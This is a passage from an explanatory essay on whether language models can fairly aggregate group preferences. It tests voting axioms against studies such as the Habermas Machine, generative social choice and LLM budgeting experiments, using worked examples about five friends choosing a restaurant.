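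Developers can also train a model to ignore order, rather than averaging over orders each time it is used. *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (2026) trains a model on groups of prompts that present the same question in different orders, and rewards it for answering consistently. *SCOPE* (2025) describes an earlier method in which a student model learns from a teacher to ignore order. Neither method guarantees that order has no effect, as averaging over all orders does. In the neural-network study, the standard network was trained with a penalty for changing the result when voters traded places, but it still violated anonymity on 22 percent of profiles.

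### What free text gives away

Neutral labels hide a name, but a message can reveal much of what the name would have. Writing "y'all" suggests a particular dialect, and someone who can only come after the school run probably has children. Messages also differ in how confident or apologetic they sound. Reordering the messages doesn't remove these clues, because each voter's wording stays with their ballot.

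Favouring confident writers doesn't violate anonymity, as explained earlier. But if men in the group tend to write more confidently, a model that favours confidence will favour men, just as it might have with their names visible.

An experiment with pseudonyms shows that the effects of masking are hard to predict. In *To Mask or to Mirror*, Qian, Tsai and colleagues (2025) had 748 people discuss a survival exercise in groups of four and elect a leader. Each group was half men. Some groups saw names and pronouns, while others saw only animal pseudonyms. The researchers then gave each participant's survey profile to a model, which read the human discussion and voted in that person's place.

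| Elected leaders who were men (%) | Names visible | Pseudonyms | Pseudonyms, no profile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 65 | 55 | |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61 | 58 | 59 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 50 | 59 | 54 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 57 | 73 | 52 |

Pseudonyms brought the human result closer to even but moved Claude Haiku 3.5 further from it. Qian and colleagues plausibly suggest that the transcripts still contained gendered cues, such as confident language, but the last column points to another cause. When the models voted in the pseudonymous groups without a participant's profile, Claude's figure fell to 52 percent. The profiles included gender, and models playing men put themselves forward as leaders more often, so at least part of the rise probably came from the profiles rather than the wording. The 16-point rise is also uncertain by about 14 points either way, with 88 groups in one condition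 and 99 in the other.

Hiding identity can hurt the people it is meant to protect. Qian and colleagues cite research in which anonymous résumés lowered hiring rates for minority candidates because employers lost context that might have countered their negative assumptions. At the dinner, a model that doesn't know Dario is fasting may read his short, unenthusiastic message as indifference.

A second model could rewrite every message in the same plain style before the aggregator sees it. This would remove dialect and tone, but Bob's "It has to be R" and Carla's "R would be nice" might then look the same, even though Bob cares more. Rewriting also can't remove people's circumstances without removing the reasons for their preferences. The second model could also misread some people's writing more often than others'. A tester can check for this by writing the same ranking in several styles and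 comparing the rewrites.

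## What is gained when the model collects ballots and a fixed rule decides?

When a model only collects the ballots and a fixed rule picks the winner, the choice satisfies every axiom the rule satisfies, and anyone with the ballots can recount them. If the model itself picked the winner, hiding names and averaging over presentation orders could only guarantee equal treatment. But the rule's guarantees apply only to the ballots as recorded, and the model can still misread a message, predict someone's ranking wrongly, or fail to draft the option everyone would have liked best.

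### What holds on the recorded ballots

Suppose the five friends send messages instead of rankings. A model turns each message into a ballot, and a program counts the ballots under a rule that the friends chose beforehand. With g for the model's reading of a message M and f for the rule,

choice = f(g(M₁), …, g(M₅)).

A program should do the counting, since models can miscount large groups.

Some systems of this kind use the Schulze method, which starts from head-to-head votes. Suppose nine people rank three drafts of a joint statement. Four rank them X, Y, Z, three rank them Y, Z, X, and two rank them Z, X, Y. X beats Y by 6 to 3, Y beats Z by 7 to 2, and Z beats X by 5 to 4, which forms a cycle. The Schulze method also counts chains of wins, and a chain is as strong as its weakest win. X reaches Z through Y with strength 6, while Z reaches X directly with strength 5, so X ranks above Z.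 X reaches Y directly with strength 6, while Y reaches X through Z with strength 5, so X also ranks above Y and wins.

Several axioms are easy to check. A Condorcet winner loses no contest, so no chain leads to it, and it wins. If a voter moves the winner up, the links leading from it never weaken and the links leading to it never strengthen, so it still wins. If every ballot ranks x above y, then y could win only if an equally strong chain led back from y to x. Every voter would then rank each option in that chain above the next, and so rank y above x, which contradicts the ballots.

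| On the recorded ballots | Borda | Schulze |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anonymity and neutrality, if the rule may report ties | yes | yes |
| Pareto efficiency | yes | yes |
| Monotonicity | yes | yes |
| Condorcet consistency | no | yes |
| Consistency | yes | no |

Anonymity also holds for the messages themselves if the model reads each one separately, without a name, because swapping messages then just swaps ballots. If the model's readings vary between runs, anonymity holds for the probabilities of the outcomes. Monotonicity and Pareto efficiency don't carry over in the same way. For example, the model could rank R lower on Eve's ballot even if she wrote more warmly about R.

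One misreading can decide a close vote. If the model records Eve's ranking of B, R, G as R, B, G, then R beats B by 3 to 2 and becomes the Condorcet winner. But each misread ballot shifts a head-to-head margin by at most two votes, so a Condorcet winner that leads every contest by nine votes still wins after any four misreadings. Nobody can calculate such a limit for a model that reads the messages and names a restaurant directly.

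### When the model reads the votes and also decides

A budgeting experiment shows how much can go wrong when a model both collects the ballots and decides the outcome. *LLMs for Resource Allocation* (Damle and Faltings, 2025) used 24 participatory budgeting elections among online workers, each with about 75 voters, 10 or 20 projects and a budget of $400,000 or $500,000. Three open models with 70 to 72 billion parameters had to choose the projects. They received the votes as numbers, as text that GPT-4o had written from the numbers, or not at all. In the last case they had to guess the votes from only the project list and the voters' age, sex and education.

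The benchmark was a greedy program that funds the projects with the most support per dollar. In the table, value is the voters' total support for the funded projects, as a share of the total the program achieved.

| | Votes as numbers | Votes as text | Votes removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Value, average of all models and prompts | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Value, Qwen2.5 72B told to optimise | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
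| Share of answers within the budget and format, average | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.72 |

Damle and Faltings take the averages to suggest that models may handle text better than numbers. But the differences are small, and Qwen2.5, the strongest of the three models, did best with numbers under two of the three prompts. More strikingly, the models did about as well without the votes as with them, so on average they probably made little use of the votes.

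Some failures were basic. In one run, Llama 3.1 70B began applying the greedy rule but stopped after allocating $137,000, while the program allocated $481,400. A quarter of the answers broke the budget or the required format. A program counting the same recorded votes would have matched the benchmark every time. The experiment didn't test a setup in which a model turns the text back into numbers and a program picks the projects, so it doesn't show how many errors the reading step alone would cause.

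Guessed votes are a poor substitute for real ones. For the most popular quarter of projects, the three models' guesses overlapped with the real list by 0.31 to 0.47, while random picks would average about 0.25.

### The Habermas Machine

The Habermas Machine, which Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues published in 2024, uses a model to draft the options and a fixed rule to choose among them. It produces one statement that a group can share, in these steps:

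1. Each participant writes an opinion on a question.
2. A language model drafts several group statements from the opinions.
3. A trained model predicts how each participant would rank the drafts.
4. The Schulze method counts the predicted rankings and picks a draft.
5. Participants criticise the draft, and the language model uses their criticism to write new ones.

According to Low, Duys and colleagues (2026), in *HABERMOLT*, it outperformed human mediators in participants' preference ratings across a large British study.

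The rule counts predicted rankings, so its axioms hold for the predictions. If all the participants prefer draft X to draft Y but the model predicts otherwise, Y can win. Pareto efficiency also applies only to the drafts on the list, so everyone might have preferred a statement that was never written. The participants' criticism can correct both problems if the next round of drafts takes it into account.

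### A proof that assumes perfect answers

When people disagree deeply, a single shared statement may have little content. In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and colleagues instead produce a slate of statements, each representing an equal share of the people. They prove that their process represents everyone fairly if a model answers two kinds of question perfectly, then test how well a real model answers them.

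The model predicts how a given person would rate a given statement. It also searches all possible statements for the one whose r-th highest rating within a group is as high as possible. With r = 20, for instance, it looks for the statement that maximizes the lowest rating among the 20 people who like it most.

The fairness condition, *balanced justified representation*, requires that the slate not ignore any group large enough to deserve a statement. Say a slate of five statements represents 100 people, with each statement assigned to 20 of them. The slate fails if at least 20 people would all rate some other statement at or above a certain level, while each of them rates their assigned statement below that level.

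The process satisfies this condition by building the slate one statement at a time:

- The model writes the statement with the highest possible 20th-best rating.
- The 20 people who rate it highest are assigned to it and leave the pool.
- The same steps are repeated with the remaining 80 people, then 60, 40 and 20.

Suppose a group of 20 or more people could complain about a missing statement that they would all rate at least 5. At the start of the round in which the first of them left the pool, the whole group was still there, so the missing statement would have had at least 20 ratings of 5 or more. The model chose the statement with the highest possible 20th-highest rating, so that rating was also at least 5. Everyone assigned to the chosen statement, including that first member, rated it at least 5, so the group has no complaint.

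The second question is hard to answer for a large population, because the prompt must include something about everyone's views. Fish and colleagues prove that no process can guarantee the condition if each question covers even slightly fewer people than one statement represents. If each question covers up to an eighth of the population, the number of questions needed can grow exponentially. The proof relies on populations in which every small group has a niche statement that only its members like, which makes the popular statements hard to find. Real opinions are unlikely to be so fragmented. If they vary along a few dimensions, such as religious to secular, the process can work from random samples whose size doesn't depend on the size of the population.

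### How well a model answers the questions

In a test of the questions, 100 US residents described their views on abortion in August 2024 and rated five example statements from 0 to 6. GPT-4o predicted each person's rating of one statement from their answers and their other four ratings. Its predictions were off by 0.93 points on average. When a person had rated two statements differently, it put the two in the right order 87.4 percent of the time.

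A model that predicts each person's preference correctly 87.4 percent of the time may be too inaccurate for close votes. If nine people split 5 to 4 between two drafts and the model's errors are independent, the predicted majority matches the real one only about 67 percent of the time. With a 7 to 2 split, it matches 96 percent of the time.

GPT-4o couldn't reliably find groups of people who might agree on a statement, so Fish and colleagues used a clustering program to form the groups and asked the model only to write a statement for each. They compared the resulting slate of five statements with five that GPT-4o wrote from everyone's answers in response to a single prompt. A new sample of 100 people rated all ten statements. For each slate, the researchers matched 20 people to each statement to maximise the average rating.

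| | Slate from the process | Slate from a single prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average rating of the assigned statement (0 to 6) | 5.31 | 5.15 |
| People represented "excellently" or "exceptionally" | 84 | 78 |
| People represented less than "well" | 1 | 3 |
| Largest group found that preferred a missing statement | 5 | 9 |

The last row counts people who all rated a statement from the other slate at some level and their own assigned statement below that level. The test found no violation on either slate, since a violation would take 20 people, but it tried only five alternatives for each. The process did better on every measure, though its lead in average ratings was small. One prompt to a capable model did nearly as well but came with no proof.

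For important decisions, Fish and colleagues suggest a final vote in which participants rate both the slate and one another's statements. The group would adopt the slate only if none of those statements revealed a violation. The final decision would then rest on participants' actual ratings instead of predicted ones.

### Errors and a word limit

The sequel, *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025), extends the proof to models that make mistakes. It also replaces the fixed number of statements with a limit on the total number of words.

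Each group now controls a share of the words proportional to its size. If 80 people have 160 words, a statement of 20 words needs ten supporters. The condition still assigns every person to one statement, which stops small groups from getting too much space. Suppose nine people hold one view and one holds the opposite. A slate with two equally short statements, one for each view, covers everyone but makes opinion look evenly split. Balanced representation requires the majority's view to take up nine-tenths of the words.

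The guarantee weakens gradually as the model's errors grow. Suppose the predicted ratings are never off by more than one point, and the model's statements always attract at least 80 percent of the supporters that the best possible statement would. Then a group may go unrepresented if it has fewer than 1.25 times the number of people normally required (13 instead of ten for the 20-word statement), or if its members would gain no more than two points from the missing statement. The limit is two points because the model may overrate the statement someone gets by one point and underrate the missing one by one point. Boehmer and colleagues prove that no process relying on answers with these errors can guarantee a smaller gap in ratings.

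The limit depends on the model's worst error, not its average error, so GPT-4o's average error of 0.93 on the abortion statements doesn't show how strong the guarantee would be. If even one error could reach three points on a seven-level scale, the guarantee would allow a gap of six points, which is the whole scale, and would rule nothing out.

In tests on four datasets of drug reviews and residents' suggestions for Bowling Green, Kentucky, the process had a higher average score than all four alternatives on every dataset. A sampled statement revealed a violation 5 to 19 percent of the time, compared with 13 to 68 percent for the alternatives. But GPT-4o supplied the ratings here too, using a different prompt, and no reviewer or resident judged the results. On reviews of an obesity drug, a prompt that contained none of the reviews scored 3.15 out of 6, compared with 3.39 for the full process,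 a difference that could be due to chance. A model can evidently guess much of what people will say about a familiar subject without reading what they wrote.

### Who writes the options and who chooses

Habermolt, a public website, goes further than the Habermas Machine by having an AI agent take part in each user's place. The agent interviews its user, keeps notes on their views and writes an opinion for each debate. Any agent may propose a joint statement. Every agent then ranks all the proposals, and the Schulze method picks the winner.

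Low and colleagues compared this design with nine others on ten debates, using GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 to judge the statements. Representativeness is the share of agents for whom the judge preferred a design's statement to the one from a single plain prompt, so the plain prompt scores 0.50. Usability runs from 1 for a bare principle to 5 for text that reads like a law. Each cell in the table gives GPT's score, then Claude's. Bradley–Terry ranks options by total wins, much as Borda does.

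| Who writes | Who chooses | Representative | Usable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One model | no choice needed | 0.50 / 0.50 | 1.8 / 1.4 |
| One model, told to be specific | no choice needed | 0.26 / 0.87 | 3.9 / 2.9 |
| One model, told to find the strongest position | no choice needed | 0.42 / 0.71 | 1.7 / 1.1 |
| Agents | agents' rankings, Schulze | 0.62 / 0.93 | 2.2 / 1.5 |
| Agents | the same rankings, Bradley–Terry | 0.57 / 0.88 | 2.3 / 1.6 |
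| One model, 15 varied drafts | agents' rankings, Bradley–Terry | 0.24 / 0.36 | 2.3 / 1.8 |
| One model, 15 strong positions | agents' rankings, Bradley–Terry | 0.14 / 0.23 | 1.9 / 1.3 |
| Agents, each from its own user's opinion | agents' rankings, Bradley–Terry | 0.20 / 0.37 | 1.8 / 1.5 |
| The same | a model, from the top three | 0.23 / 0.42 | 1.9 / 1.3 |
| The same | a model, for the most disagreeable | 0.13 / 0.11 | 1.9 / 1.2 |

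Low and colleagues conclude that there is a trade-off between representing members and being usable. Statements that stay close to everyone's views tend to be vague, but naming an institution and a deadline loses some supporters. Habermolt's own design produced the most representative statements, and the single model told to be specific produced the most usable ones.

The size of this tradeoff depends on the judge. With GPT as judge, moving from Habermolt's design to the specific prompt lowers representativeness from 0.62 to 0.26. With Claude as judge, representativeness falls only from 0.93 to 0.87, while usability nearly doubles. Both judges are models estimating what an agent's user would prefer, and the sample is only ten debates.

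Schulze and Bradley–Terry gave similar scores on the same rankings, so the choice of rule mattered little. Changing who wrote the statements made a much larger difference, but that comparison isn't quite fair, because agents wrote and ranked the website's statements over several weeks, while the other designs had a single round.

### Are the recorded ballots really the users'?

Habermolt's agents rank statements partly by criteria that their users never chose. The ranking prompt tells every agent to put vague statements low, so the Schulze method may correctly count a ballot that misrepresents a user who likes a broad statement of principle.

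The agents' opinions were also suspiciously alike. In one debate, 36 of 54 opinions that agents wrote without consulting their users began with the same four words. Across the website, the average similarity score was 0.75 among such opinions and 0.65 among those written after an interview on the topic. Only 33 opinions came from interviews, so the 0.65 is less certain.

When a new proposal arrives, the website inserts it at the middle of every existing ranking until the agents reconsider, so it can win before any agent has judged it. Suppose three drafts are in a perfect cycle, with a third of the agents ranking them X, Y, Z, a third Y, Z, X and a third Z, X, Y. If the website inserts a fourth draft in second place on every ballot, that draft beats each of the others by two to one.

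Users can correct their agent's work at any time, but of 91 users whose agents had submitted an opinion through the website, only 8 had ever revised one. Asking the five friends to confirm their ballots before the count would therefore protect them better than letting them correct the ballots afterwards.

### Letting a model choose the rule

A program can also do the counting while a model chooses the rule. *Consensus vs. Dissent* (2026) tests this on fictitious groups of five people who had rated ten restaurants. A program computes the recommendation under each of six rules. A small model, trained on 890 earlier human ratings of such recommendations, then scores each one five times for fairness, satisfaction and agreement. The group gets the recommendation with the highest average score.

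In the evaluation, 284 participants judged four groups each. Each participant saw recommendations from only one rule, or from whichever rule the model chose. The table shows their average scores on a scale from −3 to 3. "Taking turns" means that members pick restaurants one after another.

| | Fair to all | Members will be satisfied | Members will agree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model's choice of rule | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.81 |
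| Taking turns | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Additive | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| Least misery | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| Approval | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.47 |
| Majority | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Most pleasure | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.18 |

The model's choices came first on fairness and agreement and second on satisfaction, although the abstract reports first place there. The lead over the best fixed rules was small. After a correction for testing three measures, the overall difference between the seven conditions was significant only for agreement. The clearest gains came in groups split into two camps, where the model's choices beat the additive rule on fairness and agreement. There were only 16 groups, and the participants were outsiders judging how members would feel.

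This method gives up some of what a fixed rule guarantees. The model scores the six recommendations, not the rules behind them, so in effect it picks a restaurant from a shortlist of up to six. A bias towards a particular restaurant can decide which rule the group gets. Switching rules can also break monotonicity, as explained earlier. The group could avoid both problems by fixing the rule before anyone submits a ballot. But the model did best with groups split into two camps, and it needs the ballots to recognise such a split.

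## Are voting axioms the right standard for decisions in free text?

Voting axioms are a good standard when a group chooses from a short list, even if its members write messages instead of rankings. When the group's decision is itself a text, several axioms need new definitions and the majority axioms no longer work. Even with new definitions, a summary that neglects a minority can still satisfy the usual axioms.

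Endriss and Schmidtlein (2025), in *What's in an axiom?*, describe an axiom as a property that someone has argued for on normative grounds and stated precisely in mathematical terms. That precision makes axioms useful for judging a model. People can disagree about whether a model is unfair to Eve, but anyone can check whether its answer changed when Eve and Dario traded ballots, without knowing which restaurant is best. Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, which applies voting theory to training models on human feedback, note that axioms suit decisions with no obvious correct answer.

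Endriss and Schmidtlein add that nobody has to accept a given axiom in every circumstance, and that mathematics cannot determine which axioms are reasonable. An objection to one axiom in one setting therefore does not invalidate the axiomatic method.

### Anonymity and the diner with an allergy

A system that ignores every ballot satisfies anonymity. Bachmann and colleagues therefore suggest participation as a first step towards giving each person real influence, but such a system satisfies participation too, since adding a ballot never changes its answer.

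Unanimity deals with the problem better. Suppose two voters choose between R and B, and a rule may declare a tie. Each of the four possible profiles can have three results, so there are 3⁴ = 81 rules. Anonymity leaves 27 of them, including the three that return the same result whatever the votes. Adding unanimity leaves three rules, which differ only on a split vote. Adding neutrality leaves only the rule that declares a tie on a split vote. Endriss and Schmidtlein measure an axiom's strength by the share of possible rules that violate it. On that measure, anonymity scores two-thirds here, and all three axioms together score 80/81.

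Bachmann and colleagues warn that anonymity may also seem wrong when some people have more at stake. Suppose Ana, Bob, Carla and Dario each write that they would love B and be happy with R. Eve writes that she has a severe peanut allergy, that B cooks everything with peanuts and that R is safe for her. A sensible aggregator picks R, although four of the five people prefer B.

This choice violates the majority criterion and Condorcet consistency, because four of the five put B first. It doesn't violate anonymity, because the allergy is part of Eve's message and would move to Dario if they swapped messages. It doesn't matter that the real Dario can eat peanuts, because the axiom compares the actual case with an imagined one in which people have swapped preferences.

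Theorists already allow for inputs that contain more than preferences. Endriss and Schmidtlein's example is a claims problem, in which people divide something to which they have competing claims, and a person's endowment can change while their preferences stay the same. For the diners, let cᵢ stand for the facts about person i that should count. Anonymity then becomes

f(πP, πc) = f(P, c),

so the facts move with the preferences, as the agreed birthday weights did earlier.

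It is hard to decide what belongs in c. If c includes everything a person writes, a model can favour anyone whose message begins "As a mother of two" and still satisfy the axiom, because the advantage moves with the message. The group has to decide that the allergy counts and motherhood doesn't. A tester can then delete the phrase about motherhood from one message, leave the rest alone and see whether the choice changes.

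Letting one sentence outweigh four ballots also gives people a reason to lie. If the model rules out every restaurant where someone says they can't eat, Bob can eliminate restaurant B by inventing an allergy. In a group of five friends, someone would probably notice the lie, but a city that collects thousands of anonymous comments would need some way to check such claims.

### When the options are texts

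If the friends want a joint statement instead of a restaurant, nobody can rank all the possible texts, so nobody has an identifiable first choice. Bachmann and colleagues therefore restate unanimity for pairs. If everyone prefers text Y₁ to text Y₂, the system must not produce Y₂. This applies only if the system could have produced Y₁, because a chatbot may have limits its users don't know about, such as a maximum length.

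They propose restating the majority criterion in the same way, with "a majority" in place of "everyone", but that version can be impossible to satisfy. Suppose Ana, Bob and Carla ask a model to write one sentence that divides a 90-euro refund among them. If it gives each of them 30, Ana and Bob would both prefer 45 each and nothing for Carla. Ana and Carla would then prefer 60 for Ana and 30 for Carla. For any division, another one gives two people more by taking money from the third, so a majority prefers it. Every answer therefore violates the restated axiom, and any model's violation rate on this request is 100 percent.

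Dai and Fleisig's version of Condorcet consistency avoids this problem, but it is no longer about majorities. They work with reward models, which score texts, and require one text to score higher than another if the average person values it more by some margin. In the earlier ratings, Carla, Dario and Eve give R 9 points and B 10, while Ana and Bob give R 9 and B 3. R averages 9 and B 7.2, so the axiom requires R to score higher, although three of the five people prefer B. It therefore amounts to the additive rule. They see no clear way to carry over the ordinary majority criterion, because a reward model doesn't pick a single winner.

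The margin is also useful for Pareto efficiency. Almost any paragraph has a slightly better version that everyone would prefer, perhaps with a clumsy phrase removed. A strict test would fail nearly every text a model writes, so a tester should count a violation only when everyone clearly prefers the alternative.

Neutrality is harder to restate for free text. A tester can swap the names of two restaurants along with their descriptions, but a draft statement has no name apart from its wording. The closest substitute is to reword a draft without changing its meaning and check that its support stays the same. The same check works on ballots, since rewording a voter's message this way shouldn't change the preferences the model infers from it.

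Blair, Procaccia and Tambe (2026), in *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics*, show how badly some systems would do on such a check. They studied embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that a program can measure how similar the texts are. Some systems use this similarity to guess which statements a person would endorse. One participant had written that something should be legal because religion has no place in politics. The researchers wrote one version that changed "legal" to "illegal" and "no place" to "a place", and another that kept the opinion but reworded it. A standard embedding model rated the reversed version as more similar to the original (0.87) than the reworded one (0.82).

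They built 875 such cases and tested four embedding models. Random guessing would have a 50% chance of picking the statement that shares the participant's opinion.

| Correct choices (%) | Participants' real preferences | Cases with misleading wording |
| --- | --- | --- |
| sentence-T5-XL | 65.2 | 48.3 |
| e5-large-v2 | 60.4 | 26.7 |
| BGE-large | 59.2 | 6.3 |
| all-mpnet-base | 57.8 | 8.2 |

In real deliberation data, people who agree often use similar words, so similarity predicts approval to some extent. Participants approved of the most similar fifth of statements 15 to 20 percentage points more often than the least similar fifth. The misleading cases are artificial. GPT-4o wrote them to separate wording from opinion, and real debates rarely contain such near-copies. A chatbot that reads whole messages may do much better than an embedding model. But a system that groups residents by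 embeddings before drafting a statement could put opponents in the same group. Blair and colleagues reduced the problem by training an embedding model on such cases.

Near-copies of a draft can also change which draft wins, a problem theorists call cloning. Suppose ten people choose among drafts, and six prefer a compromise to a hard-line text. If a model writes the compromise twice in different words, those six votes can split 3 to 3, and the hard-line text wins under the plurality rule with 4. Each version of the compromise would beat it head-to-head by 6 to 4, so a rule that compares drafts in pairs avoids the problem. Bachmann and colleagues mention clone-proofness only as an axiom whose importance depends on the application. It matters a lot for free text because language models easily produce near-copies.

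None of these restated axioms is standard yet. *Social Choice with Text* (Grandi, Bredereck and colleagues, 2026) still presents using text-processing algorithms in collective decisions as a new research agenda.

### When context should change the choice

Independence of irrelevant alternatives is the axiom that fits text ballots worst, because people explain their preferences by mentioning outcomes that aren't among the options. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* takes an example from Pearce, a choice between two plans for five kindergarten children. Under the first, four of them get 1,001 toys each and the fifth dies of an illness. Under the second, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth is cured. Four of the five prefer the first plan, but almost everyone choosing for them would pick the second. The children's rankings of the two plans don't explain why. The explanation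 depends on how the children would compare losing a toy with dying, a comparison that involves outcomes neither plan offers them.

The paper proposes two rules that rescale each person's ratings so that their worst alternative gets 0 and their best gets 1, then add up the ratings. One rule uses only the alternatives on the menu and satisfies the paper's version of independence, under which preferences about anything off the menu can't affect the result. The other uses every alternative possible in that setting.

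The allergy shows the difference. Suppose Ana, Bob, Carla and Dario would each rate R at 0.9 on the wider scale, where 0 is a dinner that makes you ill.

| | B, menu only | R, menu only | B, all possible dinners | R, all possible dinners |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each of the other four | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Eve | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Sum | 4 | 1 | 4 | 4.6 |

The rule that satisfies independence picks B, where Eve can't eat safely, and the other rule picks R. Both rules satisfy anonymity and Pareto efficiency, so independence is the axiom to give up in this case.

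The second rule doesn't always protect Eve. If the other four rated R below 0.75, B would win. With 20 other diners, each would have to rate R above 0.95 for R to win. Anyone who thinks that no number of mild preferences should outweigh a medical emergency will want to rule out B before counting preferences.

Using context also gives the aggregator more freedom to change the result. If the list of possible dinners leaves out the ones that would make the other four ill, and R is the worst dinner left, their rating of R falls to 0 and B wins again. The paper similarly criticizes a related theory because it would let a planner justify nearly any decision by choosing which outcomes are relevant. A model that explains its choice by citing context has the same freedom, so the group should be able to see which facts it used.

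A weaker axiom from the same paper is easier to defend and to test. It requires that adding an option not change how the group ranks the existing ones if everyone rates the new option between their best and worst existing options. A tester can add such a restaurant to the menu. If the model then switches from R to B, the switch is a fault, because the new restaurant can't have revealed that anyone had more at stake than the old menu showed. The model may still switch to the new restaurant.

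### Minority views that disappear from summaries

The failure that matters most in public consultations may be one that anonymity and neutrality don't detect. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) collected 3,000 written opinions from Americans, 300 on each of ten questions, and had 18 models summarise them. To study minority views, the researchers collected another 1,000 opinions on each of two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI changes people's lives, and asked each person whether their opinion differed from that of most Americans.

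A smaller model, trained on people's ratings of summaries, then scored how well each summary captured each opinion, from 0 to 1. Opinions from self-described minorities scored lower with every model, by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. The researchers also used a program to find opinions with unusual content, which scored about 0.03 lower on tariffs and 0.04 lower on AI. When the researchers picked the same number of opinions at random, the gap was only 0.001 to 0.002.

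These gaps look small, but the best and worst of the 18 models differed by no more than about 0.1 on the same measure. The scoring model is a bigger weakness, because its scores had a correlation of only about 0.48 with people's ratings, which is much better than the best chatbot's 0.20 but far from reliable. People who called themselves a minority often wrote hesitantly, and the scoring model may give hesitant opinions lower scores whatever the summary contains. The two ways of finding minorities also picked out mostly different people, with an overlap below 10 percent.

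A model can neglect minorities in this way and still pass both symmetry tests. If two people swap opinions, the low score moves with the opinion. If the two sides of the tariff question swap sizes, the summary neglects whichever side is now smaller. The researchers found no meaningful effect from changing the order of the opinions, although their introduction lists order bias among the problems they identified.

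Most of the other axioms don't help either. Suppose 70 of 100 residents oppose a new road, 30 support it, and the summary says only that residents oppose it. If the 70 like that summary best, choosing it satisfies the majority criterion, Condorcet consistency and Pareto efficiency. But the summary fails proportional representation, which entitles the 30 supporters to part of the text, as in the proofs for slates of statements.

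A group can have the same problem over time. If the five friends split 3 to 2 between B and R every week, majority rule sends them to B every time. Each decision passes when judged on its own, but Ana and Bob never get their first choice. Bachmann and colleagues suggest judging whole sequences of decisions, so that a group making up 40 percent of the people can influence at least 40 percent of the decisions. The friends would then go to R about two weeks in five. A chatbot that starts afresh each week has no record of who lost last time, so someone has to put the earlier choices in the prompt.

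The table sets out how each axiom applies to restaurants and to joint statements.

| | People write messages, the group picks from a menu | The group's decision is a text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anonymity | Exchange whole messages, and vary irrelevant personal details separately | The same |
| Neutrality | Swap names together with descriptions | Reword drafts without changing their meaning |
| Unanimity and Pareto efficiency | Unchanged, if the model reads the messages correctly | Compare texts the system could produce, and ignore tiny improvements |
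| Majority criterion and Condorcet consistency | Reasonable when stakes are similar | Only for a fixed list of drafts |
| Monotonicity | Unchanged, but hard to test without altering tone | Only for a fixed list of drafts |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Replace with the weaker version | The same, for a fixed list of drafts |
| Proportional representation | For repeated choices | For summaries and slates of statements |

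The table omits consistency, the axiom about merging groups, because whether it is desirable depends on the purpose. It suits a summary of shared views, but it rules out always following the majority, and a group making repeated choices can sensibly violate it when trying to make up for earlier losses.

### What a good function leaves out

Suppose a model reads the five messages and announces B. Now suppose the friends instead talk for ten minutes, hear why Ana dislikes B, vote, and also choose B. The ballots and the result are the same, so both procedures do equally well on every axiom. Ana may still accept only the second decision, because the others had to listen to her and she had a chance to persuade them. This kind of acceptance matters much more for political decisions than for choosing a dinner.

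Talking can also change what people want. Revel and Pénigaud, in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, emphasise that people's preferences depend on the setting in which they decide, and that polls and other methods seldom capture them objectively. If a chatbot asks Carla "Which of these would you like?", she may answer B, but if it asks "Where would everyone be happy?", she may answer R. An axiom takes the ballots as given and compares them with the result. Revel and Pénigaud explore using AI systems to discover what a group might agree on, which puts less weight on any single set of recorded preferences.

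This objection limits what axioms can show, but they still matter. If the friends still disagree after talking, they need some way to choose one restaurant based on their final views, and it is still fair to ask whether Ana's vote counted as much as Carla's. Bachmann and colleagues say that people will often need to deliberate before they can state informed preferences about an AI system, and they don't claim that democracy is only a matter of adding up preferences.

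Axioms can also help people understand what they are consenting to. The friends can't inspect how a model weighs their messages, but they can understand a warning that the same two people may lose every week under a rule, and decide whether they mind. If Ana and Bob mind, they can stay at home. Residents can't opt out of a city's budget in the same way, so a city that lets a model choose should give them a way to challenge the result, even if the model passes every test in the table.
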